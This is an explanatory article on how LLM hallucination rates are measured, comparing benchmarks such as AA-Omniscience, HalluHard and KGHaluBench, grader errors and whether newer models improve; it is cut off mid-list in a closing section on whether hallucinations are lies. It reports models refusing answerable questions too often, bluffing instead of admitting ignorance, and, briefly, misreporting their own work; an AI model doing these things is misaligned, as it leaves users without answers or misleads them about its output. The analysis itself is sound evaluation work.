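A hallucination rate is the share of a model's output counted as hallucinated in a test. The tester chooses the questions, sets the conditions for answering, collects and grades the answers, and decides what to divide by. These choices affect the rate so much that it means little without the name of the test. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented topics. On their own test, which has harder questions and a stricter grader, GPT-5 averaged 65% even with reasoning turned on.

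### Questions and conditions

A test can only tell the best models apart if its questions are hard for them, so testers look for questions that few people would ask. For example, AA-Omniscience, which the AI comparison company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or relied on one particular document. A question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had several possible answers, so GPT-5 revised it to specify a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, a British appeal court. It discarded a question about when someone last edited the Python 3.13 documentation.

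The company also tried the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was difficult enough. A high error rate on AA-Omniscience therefore partly reflects how the company selected the questions, and it doesn't measure how often the same model will be wrong about a recipe.

A measured hallucination rate also depends on whether the things in the questions exist. Some tests ask about invented people or papers, because any confident answer must be a hallucination. Fan and colleagues compared invented artworks and research papers with real but obscure ones, using the same question templates for both. The models abstained more readily on the invented items and had more trouble with the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure painting leaves enough of a trace in the training data to give a guess a chance of being right, while an invented one leaves none. If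 so, a test that used only invented items would make the models look more reliable than they are.

The tester also has to decide whether the model may search the web. Search can make a test too easy to be useful for comparing models. GPT-5 with reasoning and search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and an estimated 3% or so of the questions are faulty, so there is hardly any room left for improvement. AA-Omniscience allows no tools, which keeps it difficult, but its results are less relevant to the many users whose chatbots search by default.

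Reasoning effort, the amount of chain of thought a model writes before it answers, is another setting that can change the rate. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high, so a rate reported without the setting could be off by 20 points. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level. It also cited more as its effort rose, from 734 different references to 1,073, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

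The wording of the instructions also matters, as GPT-5-mini's guessing in the SimpleQA rerun showed. AA-Omniscience discourages guessing with a prompt that requests only the answer and describes admitting ignorance as better than being wrong, but the prompt doesn't state the penalty for a wrong answer.

### The formulas in AA-Omniscience

A model grader compares each answer with a reference answer and assigns one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it lacks the required detail, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain without checking a table, the grade is "not attempted".

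Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The test has three main scores:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The wrong-answer share is the number of wrong answers, $i$, divided by the total number of questions. It equals accuracy minus the net score when both are on a scale of 100.

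The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly, divided by the number it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined to answer. Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate can differ greatly from the wrong-answer share, as these invented models show.

| Invented model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
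| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Never abstains, usually right | 95% | 5% | 0% | 100% | 90 |
| Cautious | 50% | 10% | 40% | 20% | 40 |
| Cautious, after learning more | 80% | 10% | 10% | 50% | 70 |

The model that always abstains gets the best possible hallucination rate and is useless. The one that is right 95% of the time gets the worst possible rate, because all of its few failures are wrong answers. (A model that got everything right would have no rate at all, since the denominator would be zero.)

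The last two rows show one model before and after it learns the answers to 30 questions it used to decline. It makes as many mistakes as before, yet its hallucination rate rises from 20% to 50%. So a new model with a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor doesn't necessarily give more false answers.

The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule. A model that always abstained would score zero and would have ranked fourth out of 36 in November 2025, because only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but the model that abstained the most still attempted 42% of the questions.

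### What did Gemini 3 Pro's 88% mean?

Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 with a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience. VentureBeat reported 88% and 85% for Google's models, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. Readers who don't know the formula are likely to misread the 88% as the share of all its answers that Gemini 3 Pro made up.

The model answered about 53% of the questions correctly. It gave a wrong answer to 88% of the remaining 47%, which is about 41% of all the questions, not 88%. It abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 6%. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives a net score of about 12, well above the 4.8 with which Claude 4.1 Opus had led the leaderboard earlier that month.

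The 88% still reflects a weakness. When Gemini 3 Pro couldn't answer a question correctly, it rarely said so, even though the prompt gave it that option. That matters to users who rely on the model to tell them when it can't answer. People could correctly cite this test to argue either that Gemini 3 Pro was unusually knowledgeable or that it was unusually prone to bluffing.

Artificial Analysis adds to the confusion by using "hallucinate" in two ways. Its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), described all but three models as more likely to hallucinate than to give a correct answer, which compares wrong answers with right ones, as the net score does. A few lines later, it used "hallucination rate" for the figure with the other denominator.

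A low hallucination rate can mislead people too. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 81% and an accuracy of 39%. The table converts these figures into answers per 100 questions and adds Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
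| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 42% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 56% |

Haiku gave fewer than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5. But the answers it did give were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's, and less likely to be right than Gemini 3 Pro's. Someone who already has an answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, which the last column shows and a hallucination rate doesn't measure.

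### The current standings

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so Gemini 3 Pro's 88% is not directly comparable with figures on the current board.

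The board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists the top three entries on each measure. The table below also includes the remaining figures, which are calculated and marked with a tilde.

| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer share | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ~69% | ~22% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~54–66% | ~14–53% | ~6–18% | 48 |
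| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | ~59% | 11% | ~5% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ~48% at most | 4% | ~2–4% | ~46 at most |

For Claude Fable 5.1, made by Anthropic, the wrong-answer share is 68 minus 46, or 22%. Dividing that by the 32% of questions it didn't get right gives a hallucination rate of about 69%. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score $N$ and the hallucination rate $h$, both written as fractions, determine the accuracy:

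$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N+h}{1+h} = \frac{0.54+0.11}{1.11} \approx 0.59$$

The ranges come from the same formula, plus the fact that a model missing from a top three can't have scored higher than the third entry. Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the three best net scores, so its net score is at most 46, and with a hallucination rate of 4% its accuracy is at most about 48%. This assumes that the company ranks the same models on every measure. If it does, Gemini 4 Argon, which has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, answers at most half the questions correctly and abstains or answers only in part on nearly all the others.

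The most accurate model, Fable 5.1, also gives a wrong answer to more than two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right. Which model is better depends on the job:

- Accuracy suits work in which someone checks every answer anyway. A lawyer looking for the name of a half-remembered case loses little from a wrong suggestion, and Fable 5.1 will supply the right one most often.
- The hallucination rate suits a system that passes unanswered questions to a search engine or a human expert. Such a system depends on the model admitting when it doesn't know.
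- The wrong-answer share suits unattended work. If a company ran 10,000 questions of this difficulty and stored the answers unread, Fable 5.1 would leave about 2,200 false entries and Carbon about 500.
- The net score suits cases in which a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

Few real tasks have exactly that balance, and changing it can change which model scores higher. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable 5.1 only 2. With a penalty of half a point, which Jackson and colleagues considered for a future version, the two are practically level at 56 and 57. With a smaller penalty, Fable 5.1 wins. The company's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, instead of using the net score.

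### Checking whether a source supports a claim

AA-Omniscience can grade each answer against a single reference because the answer is a name, number or date. HalluHard handles long replies with citations, which need a different method because they can contain dozens of claims and a false claim can come with a real source.

It has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on coding. The legal questions come mostly from an existing set that experts had verified. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30. In each three-turn conversation, the model answers the opening question and then two follow-ups, which a second model playing the user writes one at a time. Every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with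 in-text citations.

To grade the first three subjects, a model extracts individual claims that have a citation attached. Another step searches for the cited source, opens web pages and PDFs where necessary, and selects the passages most relevant to the claim. The grader then decides separately whether the source exists and matches the details given, and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. The rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of claims that the process extracted and could check.

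Fan and colleagues give an example of a claim that passes the first check and fails the second. A model described SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

Coding answers rarely cite anything, so the grader checks them for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist, and marks the whole response as hallucinated if it finds one. The overall average therefore mixes a share of responses, for coding, with a share of claims, so the figures for each subject are easier to interpret.

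| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

Search roughly halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by less than a third. As a result, Opus 4.5 had the higher average without search but the lower one with it. The rate rose slightly in two cases, Opus 4.5 on coding and GPT-5.2 on legal questions, but both rises are small enough to be chance.

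On the research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

These figures overlap because the grader, under its published instructions, marks a claim as unsupported whenever its reference fails. Excluding failed references gives a rough estimate of how often a claim with a real source went beyond what that source contained. With search, this rate fell from about 74% to 24% for Opus and from about 64% to 48% for GPT-5.2.

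Fan and colleagues offer two explanations. The models couldn't open PDF files from their search results, so they often cited papers they hadn't read in full. Claude also cited more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT cited research papers more often. Some of Opus's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read, which is sensible for many purposes but less impressive than reading a difficult paper correctly.

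The multi-turn format also raised the rate in the three subjects with citations, where models hallucinated more in later turns, partly because they reused their own mistakes. Depending on the model, between 4% and 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn of the research conversations appeared again later. In coding, the rate fell in later turns, probably because the follow-up requests were narrower, such as fixing one function.

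HalluHard also bears on the dispute over Gemini 3, because it shows a much smaller gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 than AA-Omniscience does. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro averaged a hallucination rate of 61.9% and Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0%, while their rates on AA-Omniscience differed by 30 points. Google's faster model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 69.5%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 79.5%. The two tests probably differ because HalluHard grades only the claims a model makes. Its extraction step skips expressions of uncertainty, so a model gains little by abstaining. HalluHard therefore mostly doesn't measure failure to abstain, which was Gemini 3 Pro's most distinctive fault on AA-Omniscience.

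### How model graders err

Having people check all these answers would be impractical. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check a little over 120 claims from HalluHard's research questions. They agreed on whether the source supported a claim 92.5% of the time, and the model grader agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. On 100 legal claims, a human reviewer agreed with about 86% of the grader's verdicts on whether the source supported the claim and 94% of its verdicts on whether the reference was sound.

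The grader was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected one reference because the citation ended at page 644 and the article ended at 645. It rejected another because it couldn't confirm the volume and page of a real appeals court decision. It rejected a claim about a book on learning because the model had added sample questions for a teacher that aren't in the book, though a different grader accepted them as fair illustrations. In a trademark case, it accepted a general rule about puns that the court had never stated.

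Even evenly balanced errors distort the rate, and the distortion is greatest for the best models. Suppose a grader wrongly condemns 12% of sound claims and wrongly passes 12% of hallucinated ones. If $h$ is the true rate, the measured rate is

$$0.88\,h + 0.12\,(1-h)$$

If a grader is wrong about 12% of hallucinated answers and 12% of the rest, a model with a true hallucination rate of 80% would measure at 73%, and one with a true rate of 30% would measure at 35%. A true rate of 5% would measure at about 16%, and a model that never hallucinated would still score 12%. The equal error rates are an assumption, since Fan and colleagues report only overall agreement. Still, a grader that is adequate for separating 30% from 60% may not be adequate for separating 2% from 5%.

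Short answers are easier to grade, but the rules can still be inconsistent. Jackson and colleagues' published instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader count "100.2 million" as correct when the reference is "100 million", but count "28.1 million" as only partially correct when the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than required. Another example accepts 1.75 as a person's height in meters when the reference is 1.73. The example is meant to show that the model may leave out the unit, but a grader following it literally would accept a wrong number.

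A hedged guess can also count as an abstention. In one example, a model is asked who first proposed a well-known thought experiment about fake barns. It replies that it doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, but under the instructions, the reply counts as not attempted. That seems fair to a model that plainly says it is unsure, but it also means a model can name possible answers without risking a higher hallucination rate, as long as it first says it doesn't know.

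Artificial Analysis originally used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades matched human ones better than those of the alternatives, including GPT-5. It now uses GPT-5.6 Luna. When the company upgraded the graders for its overall index in August 2026, it reported slightly higher scores and largely unchanged rankings (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So a model's rank is probably safer to quote than its exact score, particularly when the next model is only a point or two away.

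### Faithfulness to a supplied document

HalluHard lets the model choose its sources. In much professional work the user supplies them, and the model's summary or report should stay within them. Harvey LAB-AA tests whether models do this in legal work, using 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. The model has to produce finished legal documents from a set of files. The test adapts a benchmark from Harvey, which worked with Artificial Analysis on version 1.1.

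Three model graders mark each document against a list of criteria, and the test also compares the document with the source files. If the document contains a material hallucination, the task scores zero, even if the document met every criterion. Otherwise, the task's score is the share of graders that marked every criterion as met. For example, a model that scores 1, 2/3, 1 and 0 on four tasks averages 67%. If the third document contains one invented clause, the average falls to 42%.

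This is much stricter than taking off a point, and it probably better reflects the harm an error does in a contract or court filing. A low headline score can mean that the model invented things or that it left things out, and the score alone doesn't show which. Subtracting the score from 100 therefore doesn't give a hallucination rate.

Other document tests can miss some hallucinations. GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis also runs, asks 100 questions about long professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. Its grader is given the question, the model's answer and one criterion at a time, but not the document. It can detect that an answer omits a required figure or gets it wrong, but it has no way to check an unsupported remark that no criterion mentions. A medical test called MLCR-AA requires a complete answer with no claim that contradicts the patient's records. That rule catches intrinsic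 hallucinations but not necessarily extrinsic ones, which add to the source without contradicting it.

If someone cites a good score on a document test as evidence that a model "doesn't hallucinate" when given the text, the score supports that claim only if the grader compared the whole answer with the whole document.

### The cost of declining too often

A test that penalizes wrong answers gives developers a reason to make models abstain, and they can make models abstain too often. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measured both wrong answers and abstentions. It picks random entries from Wikidata, a large public database of facts, and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three specific details. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children.

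An automatic filter first sorts the replies into those in which the model declined to answer, those that didn't match a description of the subject, and those that matched it. Only the matching replies are then checked for the three details. The researchers ran 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on ten sets of 150 questions. The table gives the first-stage results for five of the models, with the last two columns calculated from the published rates where necessary.

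| Model | Declined | Didn't match the subject | Matched the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2% | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5% | 58.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 21.8% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.7% | 3.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 7.4% | 82.6% |

The first two rows are good evidence in favor of abstaining. Llama and Gemma, small models from Meta and Google, recognized the subject equally often, but Llama declined to answer far more of the other questions. As a result, it gave about half as many mismatched replies as Gemma without giving fewer matching ones.

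Among the questions GPT-5-mini answered, 7.7% of its replies didn't match the subject, compared with 8.2% for GPT-5. That rate is slightly better, but it leaves out the half of all questions that GPT-5-mini declined. GPT-5 gave nearly twice as many matching replies. Per hundred questions, a user of GPT-5-mini would have seen three or four fewer mismatched replies than a user of GPT-5, but would have had to look elsewhere for fifty answers.

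GPT-5-mini may still have been right to decline. It is a smaller model and knows less, and on SimpleQA it would have gotten most of its declined questions wrong. The test doesn't force a model to answer the questions it declines, so it can't separate sensible caution from unnecessary refusals, both of which leave the user without an answer.

GPT-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, declined more than half the questions, and about half of its remaining replies still described the wrong thing. A model that abstains often may still answer many questions incorrectly.

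KGHaluBench gives three points for a perfect reply and one for a refusal, so a model that refused every question would score a third of the maximum before an adjustment for difficulty. Gemma-2-9B scored 19.5% after that adjustment. AA-Omniscience's net score gives no points for a refusal. A third of the marks seems generous for a bare "I don't know", but Robertson and colleagues want models that decline to answer to tell the user where to find reliable information.

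## Do newer models hallucinate less?

On most tests that allow a fair comparison, newer models hallucinate less than the models they replaced, sometimes by a factor of three or more. But a few releases have been worse than their predecessors, and the best current models still give many wrong answers to hard questions. The evidence doesn't support, as a general statement, either of two claims often made in forum threads: that hallucination is nearly solved, or that it is getting worse.

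### The PersonQA figures

The claim that hallucination is getting worse is based in large part on one table. It appeared in the system card that OpenAI (2025) released in April 2025 with two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. A system card is a document in which a developer reports its safety tests of a model. This one included results on PersonQA, an in-house test that asks questions about people and checks the answers against publicly available facts. The hallucination rate was 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% and 14.8% for the older reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

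PC Gamer's headline, *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, was typical. Willison (2025) found the rise interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of such headlines, and noted that OpenAI didn't seem to have published further details of the test.

The card also gives each model's accuracy, which most of the argument left out.

| Model | Right | Hallucinated | Neither | Right, as a share of right and hallucinated |
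|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

The last two columns are based on the assumption that both published rates are shares of all the questions. This isn't stated in the card, but its SimpleQA figures are consistent with it, since the two rates add up to between 91% and 100% for each model.

If that's correct, o1 declined more than a third of the questions and o3 declined hardly any. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. If each wrong answer loses one point, o1 scores higher, 31 to 26, but if it loses only half a point, o3 does, by about 42 to 39. So o3 was worse for someone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one, and arguably better for someone who checks the answers.

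OpenAI gave much the same explanation, that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so makes more accurate and more inaccurate ones. This accounts for the numbers but not for the increase in claims, and OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to do more research. Training that rewards right answers without penalizing wrong ones could have this effect, as Kalai and colleagues later argued for models in general, but whether it did so in o3 is a guess.

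Neither model size nor long chains of thought explains the results well by itself. OpenAI said o4-mini's poor result was expected because smaller models know less, but o3-mini was also small and had the lowest rate of the four. Some people blamed long chains of thought, but o1 and o3-mini also reason at length before answering. If reasoning is to blame, the problem must lie in how OpenAI trained the later models to reason.

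The increase was also smaller on SimpleQA, where o3's hallucination rate was 51% and o1's was 44%. A rise of that size would have received little press coverage.

### After o3

Comparing each model with its direct replacement is the best way to check whether the rise continued. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* names gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, which answers without a long chain of thought. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows results for all four models on real ChatGPT requests.

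| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with at least one major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, within four months of o3. Compared with o3, its replacement cut the share of wrong claims by about two thirds and the share of answers with a major error by more than three quarters, while giving almost as many correct claims per answer. The improvement from GPT-4o to gpt-5-main was smaller, and part of it came from making fewer claims.

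These are a company's figures for its own products. An independent test, HalluHard, found less improvement. With reasoning on and web search off, the average hallucination rate was 65% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2.

The improvement wasn't steady either. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports later OpenAI results, in which a model with web access graded answers to prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations. The share of wrong claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The share of answers with a major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. Users who complained of more mistakes after moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may therefore have been right.

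It also isn't safe to join that later series to the earlier one to show a long-term trend. The GPT-5 thinking model appears in both, and its share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% in the first to 1.1% in the second, while its share of answers with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. Since the two measures moved in opposite directions for the same model, the prompts or the grading most likely changed.

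### Why longer answers can contain more errors

A model can become more reliable claim by claim and still give a larger share of answers with something wrong in them, because longer answers have more places to go wrong. Suppose an older model makes 5 claims per answer, each with a 4% chance of being false, and a newer one makes 20 claims, each with a 2% chance. If the errors are independent, the share of answers with at least one error is

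$$1-0.96^{5}\approx 18\% \qquad\text{for the older model, and}\qquad 1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\% \qquad\text{for the newer.}$$

The newer model's claims are half as likely to be wrong, but its answers are nearly twice as likely to contain an error. Real errors tend to cluster because one mistake leads to another. This lowers the share of answers with an error, but the share is still higher for the newer model.

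A mild version of this appears in OpenAI's traffic figures. The share of wrong claims was slightly lower for o3 than for GPT-4o, but o3 had a major error in slightly more of its answers. It also made about one more claim per answer.

The same arithmetic may explain a gap between two figures for a later release. RoboRhythms reports that GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer false claims than GPT-5.2, but that the share of its answers containing an error fell by only 18%. Longer answers could account for this. If each claim is a third less likely to be false but answers contain about 22% more claims, false claims per answer fall by about 18%. The gap could also arise if errors had become less clustered, so that a given number of them affected more answers.

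A newer model can seem to hallucinate less because its answers are shorter. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that answers with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. But OpenAI had tuned the update to give shorter, more direct answers. When errors are rare, halving the number of claims roughly halves the share of answers with an error, even if each claim is as likely to be wrong as before. The comparison is also with GPT-5.5 Instant rather than the previous version of Sol, so the 68% doesn't measure the effect of the update.

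A shorter answer is an improvement if it only leaves out padding, but it may be worse if it also leaves out useful information, such as a correct warning about a drug interaction.

### Knowledge, abstention and search

A model's hallucination rate can fall because it knows more, declines to answer more often, looks things up, or reasons for longer. These changes affect users differently, and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

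The SimpleQA comparison between o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI lists as its successor, is the clearest example of abstention. The newer model improved on that test only by declining to answer more often.

Google's models seem to have improved in a similar way on AA-Omniscience. Per hundred questions, Gemini 3 Pro gave about 53 right answers and 41 wrong ones in November 2025. On the harder version that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon gives about 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Because the newer version is harder, the true improvement is probably larger. Wrong answers fell by about 36 per hundred while right answers rose by about 6, so most of the change comes from the newer model declining to answer more often.

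Anthropic's models are a better case of growing knowledge, although their hallucination rates don't show it. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of 58% on the old version of the test, and Claude Fable 5.1 has a rate of about 69% on the new one. But Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right, so it answers only about 22% of all the questions wrong. Opus 4.5 would have needed an accuracy of about 62% to give so few wrong answers. Gemini 3 Pro managed only 53% on that test, so Opus 4.5 almost certainly gave more wrong answers than Fable 5.1 does.

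The same caution applies to comparisons between developers. Techyon's *Comparative Analysis* repeats a claim shared on Hacker News that GPT-5.5 hallucinates three times as often as GLM-5.2, an openly licensed model. That ratio may mainly reflect how readily each model declines to answer, and it doesn't show whether either model improved on its predecessor.

The net score avoids some of these problems. The leading score has risen from 4.8 in early November 2025 to 54 now, even though the questions are harder. That is a big improvement in under a year, whatever mix of knowledge and caution produced it.

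Web search can lower a model's hallucination rate without any change to the model, so comparing last year's model without search to this year's model with it shows little about whether the model itself improved. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* charts the rates of seven models on three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers, and the highest rate is 37.7%. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, which covers five of the seven models on the same tests, the highest is 5.7%. Search helped much less on HalluHard, probably because its questions are harder and its grader also checks the citations.

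### Longer reasoning and GPT-6.1 Terra

OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a mid-priced model, on October 26, 2026. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that its error rate at low reasoning effort was 16.7%, down from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. At maximum effort, the rate fell by 18 percentage points to 4.3%, so the older model's rate was about 22%.

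| Model | Low effort | Maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.6% | ~22.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 16.7% | 4.3% |

Comparing all four figures separates the effect of the new model from the effect of longer reasoning. Longer reasoning cut the older model's error rate by more than half, and switching to the new model at the same effort setting cut it by more than two thirds. The new model had a lower error rate at its lowest listed setting than the old one had at its highest. Someone who compared only 53.6% with 4.3% would credit the new model with both effects.

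Reasoning doesn't help every model equally, though, as Claude Opus 4.5's flat results on HalluHard's legal questions showed.

OpenAI measured performance on an internal set of prompts that tend to induce errors. Ordinary requests are presumably easier. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) mentions OpenAI's warning that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations. The error rate also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correct answers and how much from declining to answer.

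Blake (2026), in *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls*, reads the 16.7% as a failure in roughly one of every six responses, and wrongly calls it the lowest error rate businesses will encounter in use. The same model's error rate is about a quarter as high on the same prompts when it reasons for longer. The rate could be lower still for a business whose customers ask routine questions, or higher for one with harder questions.

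The result is also better evidence of progress in cheaper models than in the best ones. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、日常業務向け「GPT-6.1 Terra」発表 視覚推論やPC操作を改善* (2026) reports that Terra, at maximum effort, is about level with OpenAI's larger GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. So Terra roughly matched them at a lower price but didn't set a new standard for accuracy.

### Is hallucination nearly solved?

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has made a stronger claim than most forum posters. The Decoder quotes him as saying, "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating." Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'* reports that in November 2024 he thought people still couldn't fully trust the best answers AI could give. The Decoder points out that Nvidia profits when people believe in the growth of AI, which is a reason to check the claim but not evidence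 against it.

Newer models still hallucinate. In HalluHard's first results, the best configuration hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Newer models have come out since, but the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience still answers more than a fifth of the questions wrong, and Terra still makes errors at maximum effort.

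Huang could fairly object that these tests use questions chosen to be difficult. His claim is much closer to the truth if it means that models rarely hallucinate on everyday questions, particularly if errors are counted per claim. On prompts meant to resemble ordinary conversations, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers contained a major error. At that rate, someone who reads ten answers a day has about a 45% chance of seeing at least one major error that day. Later models may well do better, but they would have to improve a great deal before "no longer hallucinating" was a reasonable summary.

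### "You are using an old model"

People who complain about a hallucination are often told that they are using an old model, and sometimes that is enough to answer the complaint. If someone in late 2026 cites GPT-4o's results to argue that ChatGPT makes a major error in a fifth of its answers, the reply is correct, because OpenAI reports much lower rates for the model's successors on the same traffic. Pointing to the model's settings can be just as good a reply. GPT-5.6 Terra, for example, makes less than half as many errors when it has longer to reason than it does at low effort.

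Telling someone to try a better model doesn't work so well as a reply when the complaint is about what a company supplies. Van Weelie reports that in August 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, the default for people on its free and cheapest plans. GPT-6.1 Terra went to subscribers on other plans and to developers. The advice may be sensible for a free user, but it concedes that the product they were given made the mistake.

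Newer models aren't always better, either. On the figures above, o3 hallucinated more than o1 on PersonQA, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5. The person making the reply therefore needs evidence about the particular model, not just a later release date. People who say that hallucination is getting worse, meanwhile, often still rely on results from o3, which OpenAI replaced in 2025.

The reply becomes impossible to refute when people answer every failure by promising that the latest release does better. Careful tests take months, so they nearly always describe models that have since been replaced. HalluHard's best performer was Claude Opus 4.5, for example, and Artificial Analysis now lists Opus 5.5. By the time someone has tested Opus 5.5 as carefully, there will probably be a newer model to point to. Someone who claims progress can make the claim testable by naming a model, an effort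 setting and a test in advance, and saying what error rate would prove them wrong.

People often test a newer model by rerunning a prompt that an older model got wrong. This favors the newer model, because the older model's failure may have been bad luck. If the older model fails on a question 20% of the time, it would also get the question right in about four out of five reruns. A fairer test is to run both models several times, preferably on questions chosen without regard to whether either model had failed on them.

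## Is a hallucination a lie?

Most hallucinations are probably not lies, because the model has no better answer that it is holding back. Some false statements come closer, especially when a model misreports its own work and the truth is in the text in front of it. People who argue about a particular case often agree on what the model wrote but disagree about what a lie requires. There are three candidate conditions:

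- The statement is false.
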